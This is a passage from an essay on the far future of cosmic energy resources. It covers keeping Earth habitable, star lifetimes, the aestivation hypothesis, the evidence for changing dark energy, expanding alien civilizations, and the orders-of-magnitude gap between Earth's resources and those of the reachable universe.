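Their lamps would form a ring near the Moon's orbit and supply 1.75×10^17 watts of visible light, about as much power as Earth now receives from the Sun. Fusion reactors would have to produce four times that, because only a quarter would become light. Radiating away the rest would take cooling surfaces with 20% more area than Earth. The reactors would burn 1.2 tonnes of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, every second. Over a journey of 20 million years, they would use 7.3×10^17 kg, or 0.0024% of the deuterium in Jupiter.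 At that rate, Jupiter's deuterium would last about 800 billion years.

Earth's own supply is far smaller. The oceans contain about 5×10^16 kg of deuterium, which would run the lamps for little more than a million years, so humanity could not replace the Sun for long without fuel from elsewhere. For a long-term replacement, Taube and Seifritz suggest building a new star out of giant planets from other planetary systems. About 20 planets, each with ten times Jupiter's mass, would make a small red star that could shine for several hundred billion years.

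### The cost of upkeep

Until the Sun becomes a red giant, keeping Earth habitable would take little material, but the effort would be hard to sustain. A sunshade near the inner Lagrange point would drift away unless something held it in place, so it would need constant control as well as repair. Taube and Seifritz note that engineers now plan for spacecraft to last about 50 years, while a sunshade would have to work for roughly a billion.

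If people kept replacing the parts, they would not have to last that long. Replacing Gaidos's heaviest shade every 50 years would take 50 million tonnes of material a year, equal to a few percent of the world's present steel output. Lifting it out of Earth's gravity would take at least 3×10^18 joules a year, about 0.5% of the world's energy supply. Over five billion years, the material would add up to 0.004% of Earth's mass, even without recycling.

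Earth could supply all of that, but the shade would have to be in space. Under a strict terrestrial reservation, people would need permission to put it there, or they would depend on whoever controlled the rest of the solar system to shade Earth for them. Without a shade, they could use only measures available on Earth, such as reflective particles in the stratosphere or Wessels's rocket.

Earth could stay habitable for about five billion years, but only if people maintained it without long interruptions. If a sunshade failed two billion years from now, with carbon dioxide at today's level, Earth's average temperature would start rising towards 75°C. People would have to keep repairing the sunshade for about a million times as long as writing has existed.

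## How long stars and other energy sources will last elsewhere

The usual estimate is that stars will keep shining for about 10^14 years, some 20,000 times as long as the Sun has left. Adams and Laughlin (1996) made this estimate in *A Dying Universe* and named the period in which stars form and shine the *stelliferous era*. The era's length depends on how long the smallest stars burn and how long galaxies keep making new ones.

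### The lifetimes of two stars

A star's lifetime is roughly its fuel divided by the rate at which it burns it:

lifetime ∝ M X / L

M is the star's mass, X is the share of that mass that is hydrogen, and L is its brightness. Large stars have more fuel, but they run out of it sooner because they are so much brighter.

According to *Red Dwarfs and the End of the Main Sequence* (Adams, Laughlin and Graves, 2004), the Sun burns only about a tenth of its hydrogen during its steady phase, because the hydrogen outside its core doesn't mix in. Fusing that tenth, 1.4×10^29 kg, releases 9×10^43 joules, enough to maintain the Sun's present brightness for about 7.5 billion years. The steady phase actually lasts about ten billion years, so the Sun must burn slightly more than a tenth.

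A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass has a tenth of the hydrogen, but its gas circulates, so it burns nearly all of that hydrogen and has about as much usable fuel as the Sun. *The End of the Main Sequence* (Laughlin, Bodenheimer and Adams, 1997) calculates how such a star would age. It starts at 0.04% of the Sun's brightness and reaches almost 0.1% after 3 trillion years and 0.3% after 5.7 trillion. At an average of a thousandth of the Sun's brightness, its fuel would last a thousand times as long as the Sun's, or 7.5 trillion years. The paper's detailed model gives a little over 6 trillion. The star never swells into a red giant, and ends as a small white dwarf with about 1% of its mass still hydrogen.

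Adams and Laughlin also give a rule of thumb for small stars:

lifetime ≈ 10^10 years × (M/M☉)^−α

Here M☉ is the Sun's mass and α is between 3 and 4. For a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass, this gives a lifetime of 10^13 to 10^14 years, depending on α. The detailed model corresponds to an α of about 2.8. Even the smallest stars, with 8% of the Sun's mass, last only 10 to 12 trillion years in these models. No star shining today is likely to last 10^14 years, so that figure depends on stars that have yet to form.

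### When the gas runs out

A typical disc galaxy has enough gas to keep making stars at its present rate for 5 to 15 billion years. The gas will last longer, because star formation slows as the gas gets scarcer. Adams and Laughlin first assume that the rate falls in proportion to the remaining gas. A galaxy that starts with 10^10 solar masses of gas then takes 120 to 350 billion years to get down to its last solar mass of gas, or 23 times as long (23 is the natural logarithm of 10^10).

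Dying stars return some of their gas, which could extend this time by a factor of 3 or 4. Fresh gas falling into the galaxy could add a factor of 2 at most. Multiplying the largest values gives 2.8 trillion years. Adams and Laughlin nevertheless put the end of normal star formation between 1 and 100 trillion years, because the rate might fall faster than the amount of gas does. They don't calculate the size of this effect, so the top of their range is more a judgement than a result. They also mention that star formation might stop altogether once the gas became thin enough.

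Later estimates have not settled how long star formation will last. Adams and colleagues wrote in 2004 that a galaxy could sustain normal star formation for trillions of years at most, while Ord gives a range of 1 to 100 trillion years. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to research on the far future of the universe, calls the length of the era "still very, very uncertain".

A star's lifetime also depends on the composition of the gas it forms from. Each generation of stars leaves behind more elements heavier than helium. These elements trap heat inside a star, making it dimmer so that its fuel lasts longer, but they also displace some of its hydrogen fuel. Scientific American's *When 14 Billion Years Just Isn't Enough Time* reports that the first effect will outweigh the second for the next trillion years or so, making stars live longer. After that, Adams and Laughlin expect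 heavy elements to level off at about 20% of the gas. By their formulas, a star born from such gas would live only a few percent as long as a star of the same mass does today.

A possible exception is that gas rich in heavy elements might allow objects with only 4% of the Sun's mass to become stars. Their surfaces would be at about the freezing point of water, and their atmospheres would contain ice clouds. They would be more than a thousand times fainter than the dimmest stars of today, so they could last for 10^15 years or more.

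For ordinary stars, 10^13 years looks like a better estimate than 10^14, which is closer to an upper limit.

### An era with most of its light at the start

Most stars have barely begun their lives. Adams and colleagues calculate that stars with between 8% and 25% of the Sun's mass will account for about 90% of all the years that stars ever spend burning hydrogen. Starlight is divided very differently among stars of different masses.

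Today's stars in the affectable universe contain enough hydrogen to release about 1.5×10^65 joules. At their present output of 4×10^46 to 8×10^46 watts, that would last 60 to 120 billion years. Stars can burn for trillions of years only if their combined output falls far below its present level.

New stars will add to the supply, but probably won't much more than triple it. Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, estimate that 32% of the stellar mass that will ever form already exists. An earlier version of their model gave about 50%, mainly because it stopped at 200 billion years. Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving beyond z = 0*, simulated the universe up to an age of 96 billion years. In their simulation with the finest spatial detail, the total mass of stars ever formed was very close to what it would be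 if the observed decline in star formation continued. Both models leave out the heating of gas by large black holes. Other simulations suggest that this heating is an important reason for the decline in star formation, so both models may overestimate how many stars are still to come.

The late, slow phase of star formation is especially hard to model. *Galaxy Formation Efficiency and the Multiverse Explanation of the Cosmological Constant* (2018) describes an initial burst followed by a trickle that its simulations cannot capture. In an old, thin galaxy, gas might fall onto dead stars and black holes instead of forming new stars.

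Even if the supply of hydrogen tripled, it would last less than 400 billion years at stars' current output, so starlight averaged over 10^14 years could be no more than about 0.4% as strong as it is now.

This limit also casts doubt on an unpublished model, described by Adams and colleagues, in which the Milky Way merges with the Andromeda galaxy and forms one last burst of stars. The merged galaxy's light stays roughly constant for 800 billion years, because the remaining small stars brighten as larger ones die. It then declines gently for about 7 trillion years before dropping quickly. If this galaxy has a typical supply of fuel, its steady brightness must be less than half of today's for the same mass of stars, and probably much less. But the model's timing agrees with the lifetimes of small stars, and it puts nearly all the starlight in the first tenth of the 10^14 years.

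Afterwards, a few stars could still form when *brown dwarfs* collide. These objects are too small to fuse ordinary hydrogen, but two combined may be large enough. Adams and Laughlin's figures imply about one collision every 100 billion years in a galaxy like ours. If each produced a star that lasted several trillion years, the galaxy would have a few dozen such stars at a time, which together would be much fainter than the Sun.

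### Arriving while stars still burn

By Ord's figures, an expanding civilization would get to half of the galaxies it can reach within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion, long before this. The same times apply at any constant fraction of light speed, because a slower civilization has a smaller region to cross.

The stars the civilization found would be older and smaller on average. Under Adams and Laughlin's rule with an exponent of 3, recently formed stars with more than about 70% of the Sun's mass will have died within 30 billion years, and those with more than about half the Sun's mass within 100 billion. A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass would still have more than 98% of its life left.

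At today's output, stars would burn between a quarter and a half of their hydrogen in 30 billion years. The output is falling, so the real loss should be smaller. Waiting that long to collect starlight would therefore reduce the available energy by less than a third of an order of magnitude, far less than the uncertainty that comes from not knowing how fast spacecraft can travel.

### Energy after the stars

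The end of the stars is a natural deadline only for a civilization that depends on starlight. One that could take stars apart could store the hydrogen and burn it as slowly as it liked, though this would not increase the total energy. All the Sun's hydrogen would release about 9×10^44 joules if fused. If a civilization used that energy at the rate sunlight now reaches Earth, it would last 1.6×10^20 years, more than a million times the length of the stelliferous era.

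Some fuel will remain even if nobody stores any. Adams and Laughlin estimate that brown dwarfs will make up about 10% of the mass of the objects left when normal star formation and burning end, with almost all their hydrogen unburned. White dwarfs, the remains of small and medium stars, will make up 88%, and neutron stars most of the rest. Dropping this matter into black holes would release more energy than the stars did.

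The later deadlines are much farther away:

| Event | Years from now |
|---|---|
| Normal star formation ends | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Most dead stars escape from their galaxies | 10^19 to 10^20 |
| Protons decay, if they decay at all | 10^30 to 10^40 |
| Black holes evaporate | 10^60 to 10^100 |

The second date could matter most to a civilization that had left its dead stars where they were, because it would then have to gather them from intergalactic space. The last two dates come from theory alone, since nobody has seen a proton decay or a black hole evaporate.

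### The case for waiting until the universe is cold

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilization wanting to do as much computing as possible should store its energy until the universe is much colder. They proposed this to explain why we see no aliens. Old civilizations may have already spread through space and now be dormant, or *aestivating*, as some animals are during a hot summer.

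Their argument rests on *Landauer's principle*, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

T is the temperature of the surroundings that receive the waste heat, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Computation that can run backwards could avoid most of this energy use, but every computer makes errors, and correcting them eventually requires erasing bits.

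The coldest widely available place to put waste heat is the background radiation that fills space, now at 2.7 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). At that temperature, one joule can erase about 4×10^22 bits. The radiation cools as space expands, so a joule will erase more bits later. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that in about 1.4 trillion years the temperature will reach a floor of about 3×10^-30 kelvin, set by faint radiation from the cosmic event horizon. Each joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can now.

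On these assumptions, converting Earth's entire mass into energy in that distant future would power more computation than burning the entire observable universe today. But the multiplier would also apply to other matter saved until then, so it would not by itself change Earth's share.

Sandberg and colleagues don't expect anyone to achieve the full gain. Below about 10^-8 kelvin, a temperature the background radiation will reach in about 270 billion years, quantum effects rather than heat would limit error correction. Computing also produces heat, which takes longer to radiate away at lower temperatures. At 10^-30 kelvin, a computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies would have to wait about 10^17 years after erasing each bit. They worked out several ways in which such a computer could spend the ordinary matter of its supercluster:

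| Working temperature | Time to use the energy | Bits erased | Gain over 2.7 kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6×10^-6 K | 10^33 years | 10^90 | 4×10^5 |
| 10^-8 K | 6×10^44 years | 10^93 | 3×10^8 |
| Near 10^-30 K | more than 10^100 years | 10^115 | about 10^30 |

(The paper gives 10^80 bits for the first row, but its own figures for power, time and temperature imply about 10^90.) If protons decay after 10^33 or 10^34 years, only the first of these schedules could finish, and the gain would be five or six orders of magnitude instead of thirty.

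### Why waiting may be unnecessary

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept Landauer's principle but reject the conclusion. They argue that the resource a computer uses up is negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from maximum disorder. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error, regardless of the sky's temperature.

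They first built a simple model in which Sandberg and colleagues would be right. It has a memory full of random bits, a store of energy, a machine that erases the bits and a sky that gets colder. The store can supply work but cannot absorb disorder, so erasing bits pushes disorder into the sky. This takes energy in proportion to the sky's temperature, so erasing the same bits later takes less energy.

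Real matter is not like that store. The universe is full of things at different temperatures, and an ideal engine can run on the heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one. The engine can power the erasing machine, which puts the disorder from the memory into the cold object. This can go on until the two objects reach the same temperature. If S is their disorder at the start, measured in natural units, and S_max is the most they can have with the same total energy, the number of bits erased is:

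N = (S_max − S) / ln 2

This formula doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky. No energy leaves the two objects, so the heat they contain at the end can still be used later, when the sky is colder. A civilization could therefore do all this computing now without losing any of the gain from waiting.

Waiting starts to matter once everything the civilization controls has reached a single temperature, T_R. It can then get more work only from the difference between its own matter and the sky. For matter that needs a fixed amount of heat, C, to warm by one degree, Bennett and colleagues find that the number of bits it can erase is:

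N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

At 300 kelvin, with the sky at 2.7 kelvin, the second bracket is about 105. If the civilization waits until the sky is at 10^-8 kelvin, the bracket is 3×10^10, nearly 300 million times as large. If it instead started early and continued as the sky cooled, it would lose almost the whole gain, because the matter would cool along with the sky and the temperature difference between them would never again be large.

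Even then, the civilization might not have to wait. It could build an insulated box around some of the background radiation, use its remaining heat to run an engine and put the resulting disorder into the box. The disorder would stay under its control, so it could reverse the process later. It could repeat this as long as it could find matter for more boxes. Bennett and colleagues conclude that until a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within that matter, it has no reason to wait. Until then, a cooling sky is an extra reason to expand, since even inert matter at a uniform temperature is useful as a container.

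They make two further objections. First, cooling a computer need not waste energy, because an ideal machine can recover the work when the computer warms up again. Second, Sandberg and colleagues treat error correction as the only unavoidable energy loss, but running a computer at any finite speed also loses energy through something like friction. Slower operation reduces this loss but allows more errors per step, so the best speed may not be the slowest possible one.

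The reply shows that a civilization need not lie dormant now, but only if its machines are nearly perfect. A civilization that lets waste heat escape into today's sky, as people do on Earth, loses the chance to use that energy more efficiently later. The reply also leaves open a possible gain at the very end, although Bennett and colleagues doubt it. Heat would pass to the sky ever more slowly as the sky's radiation thinned, insulation can't be perfect, and their model ignores the expansion of space except for its effect on temperature.

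It would be hard to take advantage of a colder sky on a living Earth. Erasing a bit at Earth's average surface temperature of 15°C takes about a hundred times as much energy as it would at the temperature of today's background radiation, and a planet kept warm enough for people cannot cool along with that radiation. If others waited for the sky to cool before computing, Earth's share of all computation could be many orders of magnitude smaller than its share of energy.

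Earth will remain habitable for one to two billion years, while stars will last for 10^14 years, which is 50,000 to 100,000 times as long, or about five orders of magnitude. The difference would be about four orders of magnitude if the last ordinary stars went out after 10^13 years. Neither ratio can be used to scale Earth's share of today's starlight, because the stars will give off most of their light in a small part of that time.

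## How changing dark energy or alien civilizations would alter the reachable share

The estimate of nearly 20 billion galaxies within reach of light assumes that dark energy keeps the same density forever and that no other civilization takes those galaxies first. If dark energy fades, the number of reachable galaxies could grow without limit, or the universe could collapse. If other civilizations are also expanding, one from Earth might get less than 0.01% of the galaxies it could otherwise reach.

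### The parameter w

Cosmologists describe dark energy by its pressure divided by its energy density, a ratio they call w. In general relativity, pressure contributes to gravity as well as energy does. With both in the same units, the expansion speeds up or slows down according to:

ä/a = −(4πG/3)(ρ + 3p)

Here ä is the acceleration of the scale factor, ρ is the density of everything in the universe and p is its pressure. A substance with w below −1/3 makes ρ + 3p negative, so it speeds the expansion up. If w is constant, it also determines how the substance thins out as space grows:

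ρ ∝ a^(−3(1+w))

Ordinary matter has w = 0, and dark energy of constant density has w = −1. The table shows how far light leaving now could travel if w had other constant values, with Ord's figures for everything else.

| w | Comoving radius within reach of light | Volume compared with w = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 14.3 billion light years | 0.65 |
| −1 | 16.5 billion light years | 1 |
| −0.9 | 19.4 billion light years | 1.6 |
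| −0.8 | 23.7 billion light years | 3 |
| −0.5 | 67 billion light years | about 70 |
| −1/3 or above | no limit | no limit |

If the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density is between −1 and −1/3, dark energy thins out, but more slowly than matter does. The expansion keeps accelerating, and there is still a horizon, but it is farther away than it would be at a ratio of −1. If the ratio stays at −1/3 or above, there is no horizon. The ratio can't be that high today, because the expansion is accelerating, but it might be in the future.

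If w stays below −1, dark energy gets denser as space grows, and the scale factor becomes infinite in a finite time. This event, called the *Big Rip*, would tear apart galaxies, stars and finally atoms. With w = −1.1, it would happen in about 114 billion years. The volume within reach would be only a third smaller, but nobody could store energy for use after that.

If w is constant, measurements put it close to −1. The DESI collaboration's *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) combines three kinds of data and reports values between −0.97 and −1.00, with uncertainties below 0.03. Even −0.97 would add only about 15% to the reachable volume. For dark energy to change the total much, w would have to vary over time.

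### The evidence that dark energy is changing

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies in three dimensions. Pressure waves in the hot gas of the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be about 480 million comoving light years apart than slightly closer or farther apart. Astronomers can calculate this length, so DESI uses its apparent size at different distances to measure how fast space was expanding at different times.

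The 2025 results used more than 14 million galaxies and quasars (very bright galaxy cores). The collaboration combined them with the radiation left over from the early universe and with Type Ia supernovae, the exploding stars that first revealed the acceleration. It then fitted a straight line for w:

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Here w₀ is today's value and wₐ measures the change. Constant dark energy has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. The best fits have w₀ above −1 and wₐ below zero, so dark energy was once getting denser and is now thinning out. The evidence for this over constant dark energy is only 1.7 sigma from the DESI data alone. It rises to 3.1 sigma with the early radiation included, and adding supernovae gives between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on which set of supernovae is used.

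Astronomers have since revised all three supernova sets. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the revisions and merges two of the sets into a larger one, Unite, with 2,884 supernovae.

| Supernova set | Preference for changing dark energy in 2025 | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.8 sigma | 3.2 sigma |
| Union3 | 3.8 sigma | 3.4 sigma |
| Dark Energy Survey, five years | 4.2 sigma | 3.2 sigma |
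| Unite | | 3.3 sigma |

The revised figures agree much better than before, since the strongest result has weakened and the weakest has grown stronger, although they don't all use the same statistics or the same data on the early radiation. Chance would produce a 3.3 sigma deviation about one time in a thousand. Physicists usually want five sigma, or less than one in a million, before they announce a discovery. A Bayesian comparison, which penalizes a model for its extra parameters, only weakly favors changing dark energy.

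Errors in the data are a more serious worry than chance. In *Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?*, Capozziello, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that the preference for changing dark energy disappeared when they removed a group of nearby supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey's set. Older surveys had observed these supernovae with other telescopes, so a small mismatch between how their brightness and that of the distant supernovae was measured could look like a change in dark energy.

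Efstathiou (2026), in *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations*, makes a similar case with the revised sets. Without the early radiation, DESI and supernovae give a preference for changing dark energy of 1.6 sigma with Unite and 2.0 sigma with the Dark Energy Survey's revised set. The latter preference drops to 0.25 sigma without the nearby supernovae. Efstathiou argues that astronomers would need to match brightness across the whole sample to about 1% to rule out constant dark energy. The early radiation may also be misleading, because its estimate of the density of matter depends on how much of the radiation was scattered after the first stars formed, which is hard to measure. In one comparison, loosening the assumption about this scattering reduced a disagreement with the other data from 3.1 sigma to 1.3.

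Other cosmologists find the evidence for changing dark energy persuasive. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) still calls it convincing after the revisions, and the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans says "I'm very convinced about the result" in Schilling (2026), *Dark energy could be fading*. Kolonia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances*, tested whether the published error bars might be too small or miss correlations between the supernova sets, and the preference for changing dark energy survived. Their test answers criticism of the error bars, but it doesn't rule out a shift in the measured brightness itself.

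*DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) updated DESI's analysis with a more precise measurement of the distant universe. When the DESI data are combined with the cosmic microwave background, the preference for changing dark energy over constant dark energy is now 2.7 sigma, down from 3.1. Adding supernovae raises it to 3.2 sigma. The evidence is too strong to dismiss as a fluke, but it depends too much on calibration to overturn the standard model.

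Better data on dark energy are due soon. DESI has mapped more than 47 million galaxies and quasars, and the first dark energy results from all five years of observations should come in 2027, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *DESI completes planned 3D map of the universe and continues exploring*. The European space telescope Euclid released its first large data set in November 2026, but the products needed for cosmology will follow in June 2027, according to Aussel (2026), *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*.

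### Why the past does not settle the future

Even a firm detection of changing dark energy wouldn't tell us how it will behave in the far future, because formulas that fit the past about equally well can diverge completely later. The straight-line formula is a convenient summary of the past, but according to DESI's 2025 paper it doesn't come directly from any physical model. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO, CMB*, tried five formulas and found preferences for changing dark energy from 2.1 to 3.7 sigma, depending on the formula and the supernova set.

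If w continues along the straight line, the acceleration ends in about 10 billion years with the values from Unite (w₀ = −0.86 and wₐ = −0.60), and in about 5 billion with DESI's 2025 values for the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae (−0.75 and −0.86). But the line keeps rising, and in the Unite fit w passes 1 by the time distances have roughly quadrupled. That is impossible for the simplest kind of changing dark energy, a slowly evolving field with positive potential energy.

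*Dark Energy and the Fate of the Universe* (2003) gives a more basic reason for doubt. It takes a model in which dark energy gradually thins out and adds a negative constant to its density. If the constant is a millionth of today's density, no present measurement could detect it. But when the universe is about a thousand times its present age, the constant would cancel the remaining dark energy, and the universe would start to collapse.

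### If the acceleration ends

If the universe's expansion stopped accelerating for good, there would be no horizon, and distant settlements could stay in touch. The amount of the cosmic endowment that a civilization could use would not be fixed, but would depend on how long it was willing to travel.

The straight line from Unite gives a sense of the timing, whatever its faults as physics. Light leaving Earth now would pass 16.5 billion light years in about 33 billion years. After 114 billion years it would have covered twice that distance, and so eight times the volume. Later on, matter would dominate again, and the volume reached would grow roughly in proportion to time:

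| Years from now | Comoving distance covered by light | Volume compared with the affectable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1×10^11 | 33 billion light years | 8 |
| 10^12 | 115 billion light years | 300 |
| 10^13 | 340 billion light years | 9,000 |
| 10^14 | 840 billion light years | 130,000 |

Stars will probably give off most of their light in the first few hundred billion years, so a civilization that relied on starlight would gain only one or two orders of magnitude. One that could burn leftover hydrogen or drop dead stars into black holes would gain about five orders of magnitude by the end of the stelliferous era, and more after that.

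Dark energy could also fade for a while and then settle at a lower, constant density. There would still be a horizon, but it would be farther out than 16.5 billion light years.

### If the universe collapses

*The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) predicts a collapse much sooner. In its model, dark energy combines a field of extremely light particles called axions, whose energy falls over time, with a negative constant. Today the field outweighs the constant, so the expansion accelerates. In the best fit, the field weakens until the expansion stops in about 11 billion years, when distances are 1.69 times what they are now. The universe then contracts and ends in a *Big Crunch* about 20 billion years from now.

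This date is much less certain than it looks. The data hardly constrain the size of the negative constant. Luu and colleagues fitted positive and negative constants separately, and the best positive fit is consistent with ordinary constant dark energy and no axions. They concentrated on the negative case partly because of the 4.2 sigma result, whose significance has since fallen to 3.2 sigma. *Supergravity, Dark Energy and the Fate of the Universe*, an earlier paper, described axion models in which the universe collapses in 10 to 20 billion years.

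A crunch would reduce a civilization's time more than its territory. Contraction brings galaxies closer together, so light leaving now could still travel about 14.5 billion comoving light years before the end, reaching about two-thirds of the volume of the affectable universe. But it would reach most of those galaxies shortly before the crunch. If galaxies kept their present brightness, a civilization expanding at nearly light speed could collect a total of 4×10^63 to 8×10^63 joules of starlight, about an order of magnitude less than today's stars will still emit.

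Earth would lose little by comparison, because without intervention it will become uninhabitable long before 20 billion years have passed. Its share of the total energy would therefore be about ten times as large as in a universe that expands forever.

### If other civilizations are expanding too

Olson, who also calculated how far a distant settlement could be and still signal home, built a model of many civilizations spreading at once in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015). They appear at random places and times, and each spreads outwards as a sphere at a fixed speed. The share of space that is still empty at time t is:

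g(t) = exp(−∫ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′)

Here f(t′) is the number of civilizations that appear per unit of volume and time at an earlier moment t′, and V(t′, t) is the comoving volume that a civilization starting at t′ could fill by time t. The integral is the average number of spheres that would cover a given point if they could overlap. When that average is 0.7, half of space is still empty.

The formula doesn't give the rate at which such civilizations appear, which Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimated in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They assume that life must pass through several very unlikely "hard steps" to produce a civilization. If there are n steps, the chance of completing them all by time t grows as t^n, so planets that stay habitable for longer have a much better chance. Because small stars last for trillions of years, Hanson and colleagues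 calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear later than today, unless there are fewer than three steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

Humanity therefore seems strangely early. Hanson and colleagues explain this with a deadline. Expanding civilizations will fill the universe fairly soon and prevent new ones from arising in the space they occupy, so anyone who appears at all has to appear early. Their model has three parameters:

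- the number of hard steps, which they estimate from the timing of major events in the history of life on Earth;
- how often expanding civilizations appear, which they estimate by treating humanity's date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations arise;
- the speed of expansion, which must be a large fraction of light speed, because slower civilizations would fill large areas of our sky before they arrived, and we see none.

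"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that expanding civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually control about 10^5 to 3×10^7 galaxies, and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

The two results are consistent. At the galaxy density Ord uses, a sphere containing 10^5 galaxies has a radius of about 0.3 billion light years, and one containing 3×10^7 has a radius of about 2 billion light years. These are roughly the distances that a civilization expanding at nearly light speed would cover before meeting its neighbours.

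Ord counts about 1.8×10^10 galaxies in the whole affectable universe, so rival civilizations would reduce the total by a factor of 600 to 180,000. The sunlight reaching Earth is about 5×10^-30 of the starlight in the affectable universe, but it would be between 3×10^-27 and 10^-24 of the starlight in this smaller territory.

This loss overlaps with the loss from slow spacecraft. At half of light speed, a civilization could reach only 2.2 billion galaxies even without rivals, so being confined to the same territory would reduce its reach by a factor of about 100 to 10,000.

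### Doubts about the alien estimate

Much of the argument depends on hard steps, which may not exist. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that intelligent life may have appeared when it did because Earth's surface only then became suitable, for example by gaining enough oxygen. A step that happened only once could also have been easy, if the first species to take it kept others from taking it or if its rivals died out. Without hard steps, neither the t^n rule nor the estimate of how early we are has a clear basis.

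Humanity may also have no competitors. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) replaced single guesses about the origin of life and intelligence with the full range of scientific uncertainty. They estimated a 39% to 85% chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. The affectable universe has about 1/22 of that volume, so the chance that no other civilization has arisen there is at least as high, although some could still appear later.

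Tristan Cook (2022) rebuilt the model in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* ("grabby" is Hanson's word for civilizations that expand and keep others out). Cook used probability distributions for the uncertain inputs and compared rules for reasoning from our own existence. The *self-indication assumption* gives more weight to universes with more observers in our position, which favours ones where civilizations are common. The *self-sampling assumption* treats us as a random member of some group of observers, and the result depends on the group chosen. The choice of rule strongly affects how much space the model leaves for a civilization from Earth, and philosophers have not agreed on which rule is right.

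The case that rival civilizations would cut Earth's reachable share by three to five orders of magnitude is therefore much weaker than the case for the horizon, which follows from measured quantities. But rivals would matter even more if the universe's expansion stopped accelerating. The reachable region would then grow without limit and almost certainly contain other civilizations, which could stop Earth's expansion even without a horizon. If the nearest were as close as Hanson and colleagues estimate, the end of the acceleration would add almost nothing to Earth's territory.

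## How many orders of magnitude separate Earth from the whole

The sunlight that falls on Earth while it remains fit for plants will add up to about one part in 10^31 of the light that stars in the affectable universe have yet to emit. A civilization expanding at half the speed of light would reach only an eighth of those stars, and Earth's sunlight is about one part in 10^30 of the light they have yet to emit. That is roughly the ratio of one kilogram to half the mass of the Sun.

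The gap is very different when measured in other units. It is about 26 orders of magnitude for mass in stars, and between 16 and 19.5 for Earth-like planets.

### The gap in each unit

To find the gap in orders of magnitude, divide the larger quantity by Earth's and take the base-ten logarithm. For the power of starlight today, this gives:

log₁₀(4×10^46 W / 1.74×10^17 W) = 29.4

The same calculation works for other quantities and for smaller territories:

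| Quantity | Gap between Earth and the solar system | Earth and the Milky Way | Earth and the affectable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of starlight today | 9.3 | 20.4 | 29.4 to 29.7 |
| Starlight still to come | 9.8 to 10.6 | 21.3 to 22.0 | 30.5 to 31.2 |
| Hydrogen (Earth's oceans against stars) | 10.0 | 21.1 | 30.2 |
| Energy from dropping stars into black holes | – | 23.1 | 32.2 |
| Mass (Earth against stars) | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.7 |
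| Mass (Earth against all ordinary matter) | – | – | 27.1 |
| Mass (Earth against all matter, including dark matter) | – | – | 27.8 |
| Earth-like planets, if one star in ten has one | 0 | 10.4 | 19.5 |

These figures are based on a Milky Way of 250 billion stars averaging half the Sun's mass. The two rows that compare energy stocks use the sunlight Earth would receive over the next 1.8 billion years, about how long Haqq-Misra and Wolf think plants could survive. That comes to 10^34 joules at the Sun's present brightness, and the Sun's brightening would add less than a tenth. The last column covers everything that light could reach, so it is an upper limit for any real civilization.

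The gap is smaller for mass than for light because Earth's mass, as a fraction of the Sun's, is more than 6,000 times the fraction of sunlight Earth receives. This difference of nearly four orders of magnitude also holds for the larger territories.

The black-hole row is less fair to Earth than the others because it doesn't count Earth's own mass. Dropping a thousandth of Earth into a black hole would release 3×10^37 joules, about 3,000 times all the sunlight Earth will receive in 1.8 billion years. If both sides could convert all their mass to energy, the gap would equal the gap in mass, about 26 orders of magnitude when the other side has only stars. But a terrestrial reservation contains no black hole, and people living on Earth couldn't use the energy much faster than sunlight arrives without overheating the planet. Comparing Earth's sunlight with other people's black holes is therefore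 fair for an Earth that stays habitable, as long as it is clear that the two sides use different technologies. The gap in this comparison would reach 33.5 orders of magnitude if the others also gathered the thin gas between galaxies.

Some projects need their resources in one place. Ord points out that the Virgo cluster, which gravity will hold together, has around 1,000 galaxies, and that larger clusters exist. A civilization could bring together the matter of at most about 2 billion galaxies, because nothing could be brought back from farther away. Earth's future sunlight is about 24 orders of magnitude below that of 1,000 average galaxies, and about 30 below that of 2 billion.

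Ord extends the Kardashev scale down to about 10^8 watts, the power used by Mesopotamia when writing began. All the starlight in the affectable universe is nearly 39 orders of magnitude greater. Humanity has covered about an eighth of those orders of magnitude, and a society confined to Earth that used all of the planet's sunlight would have covered a quarter.

### Why multiplying power by time goes wrong

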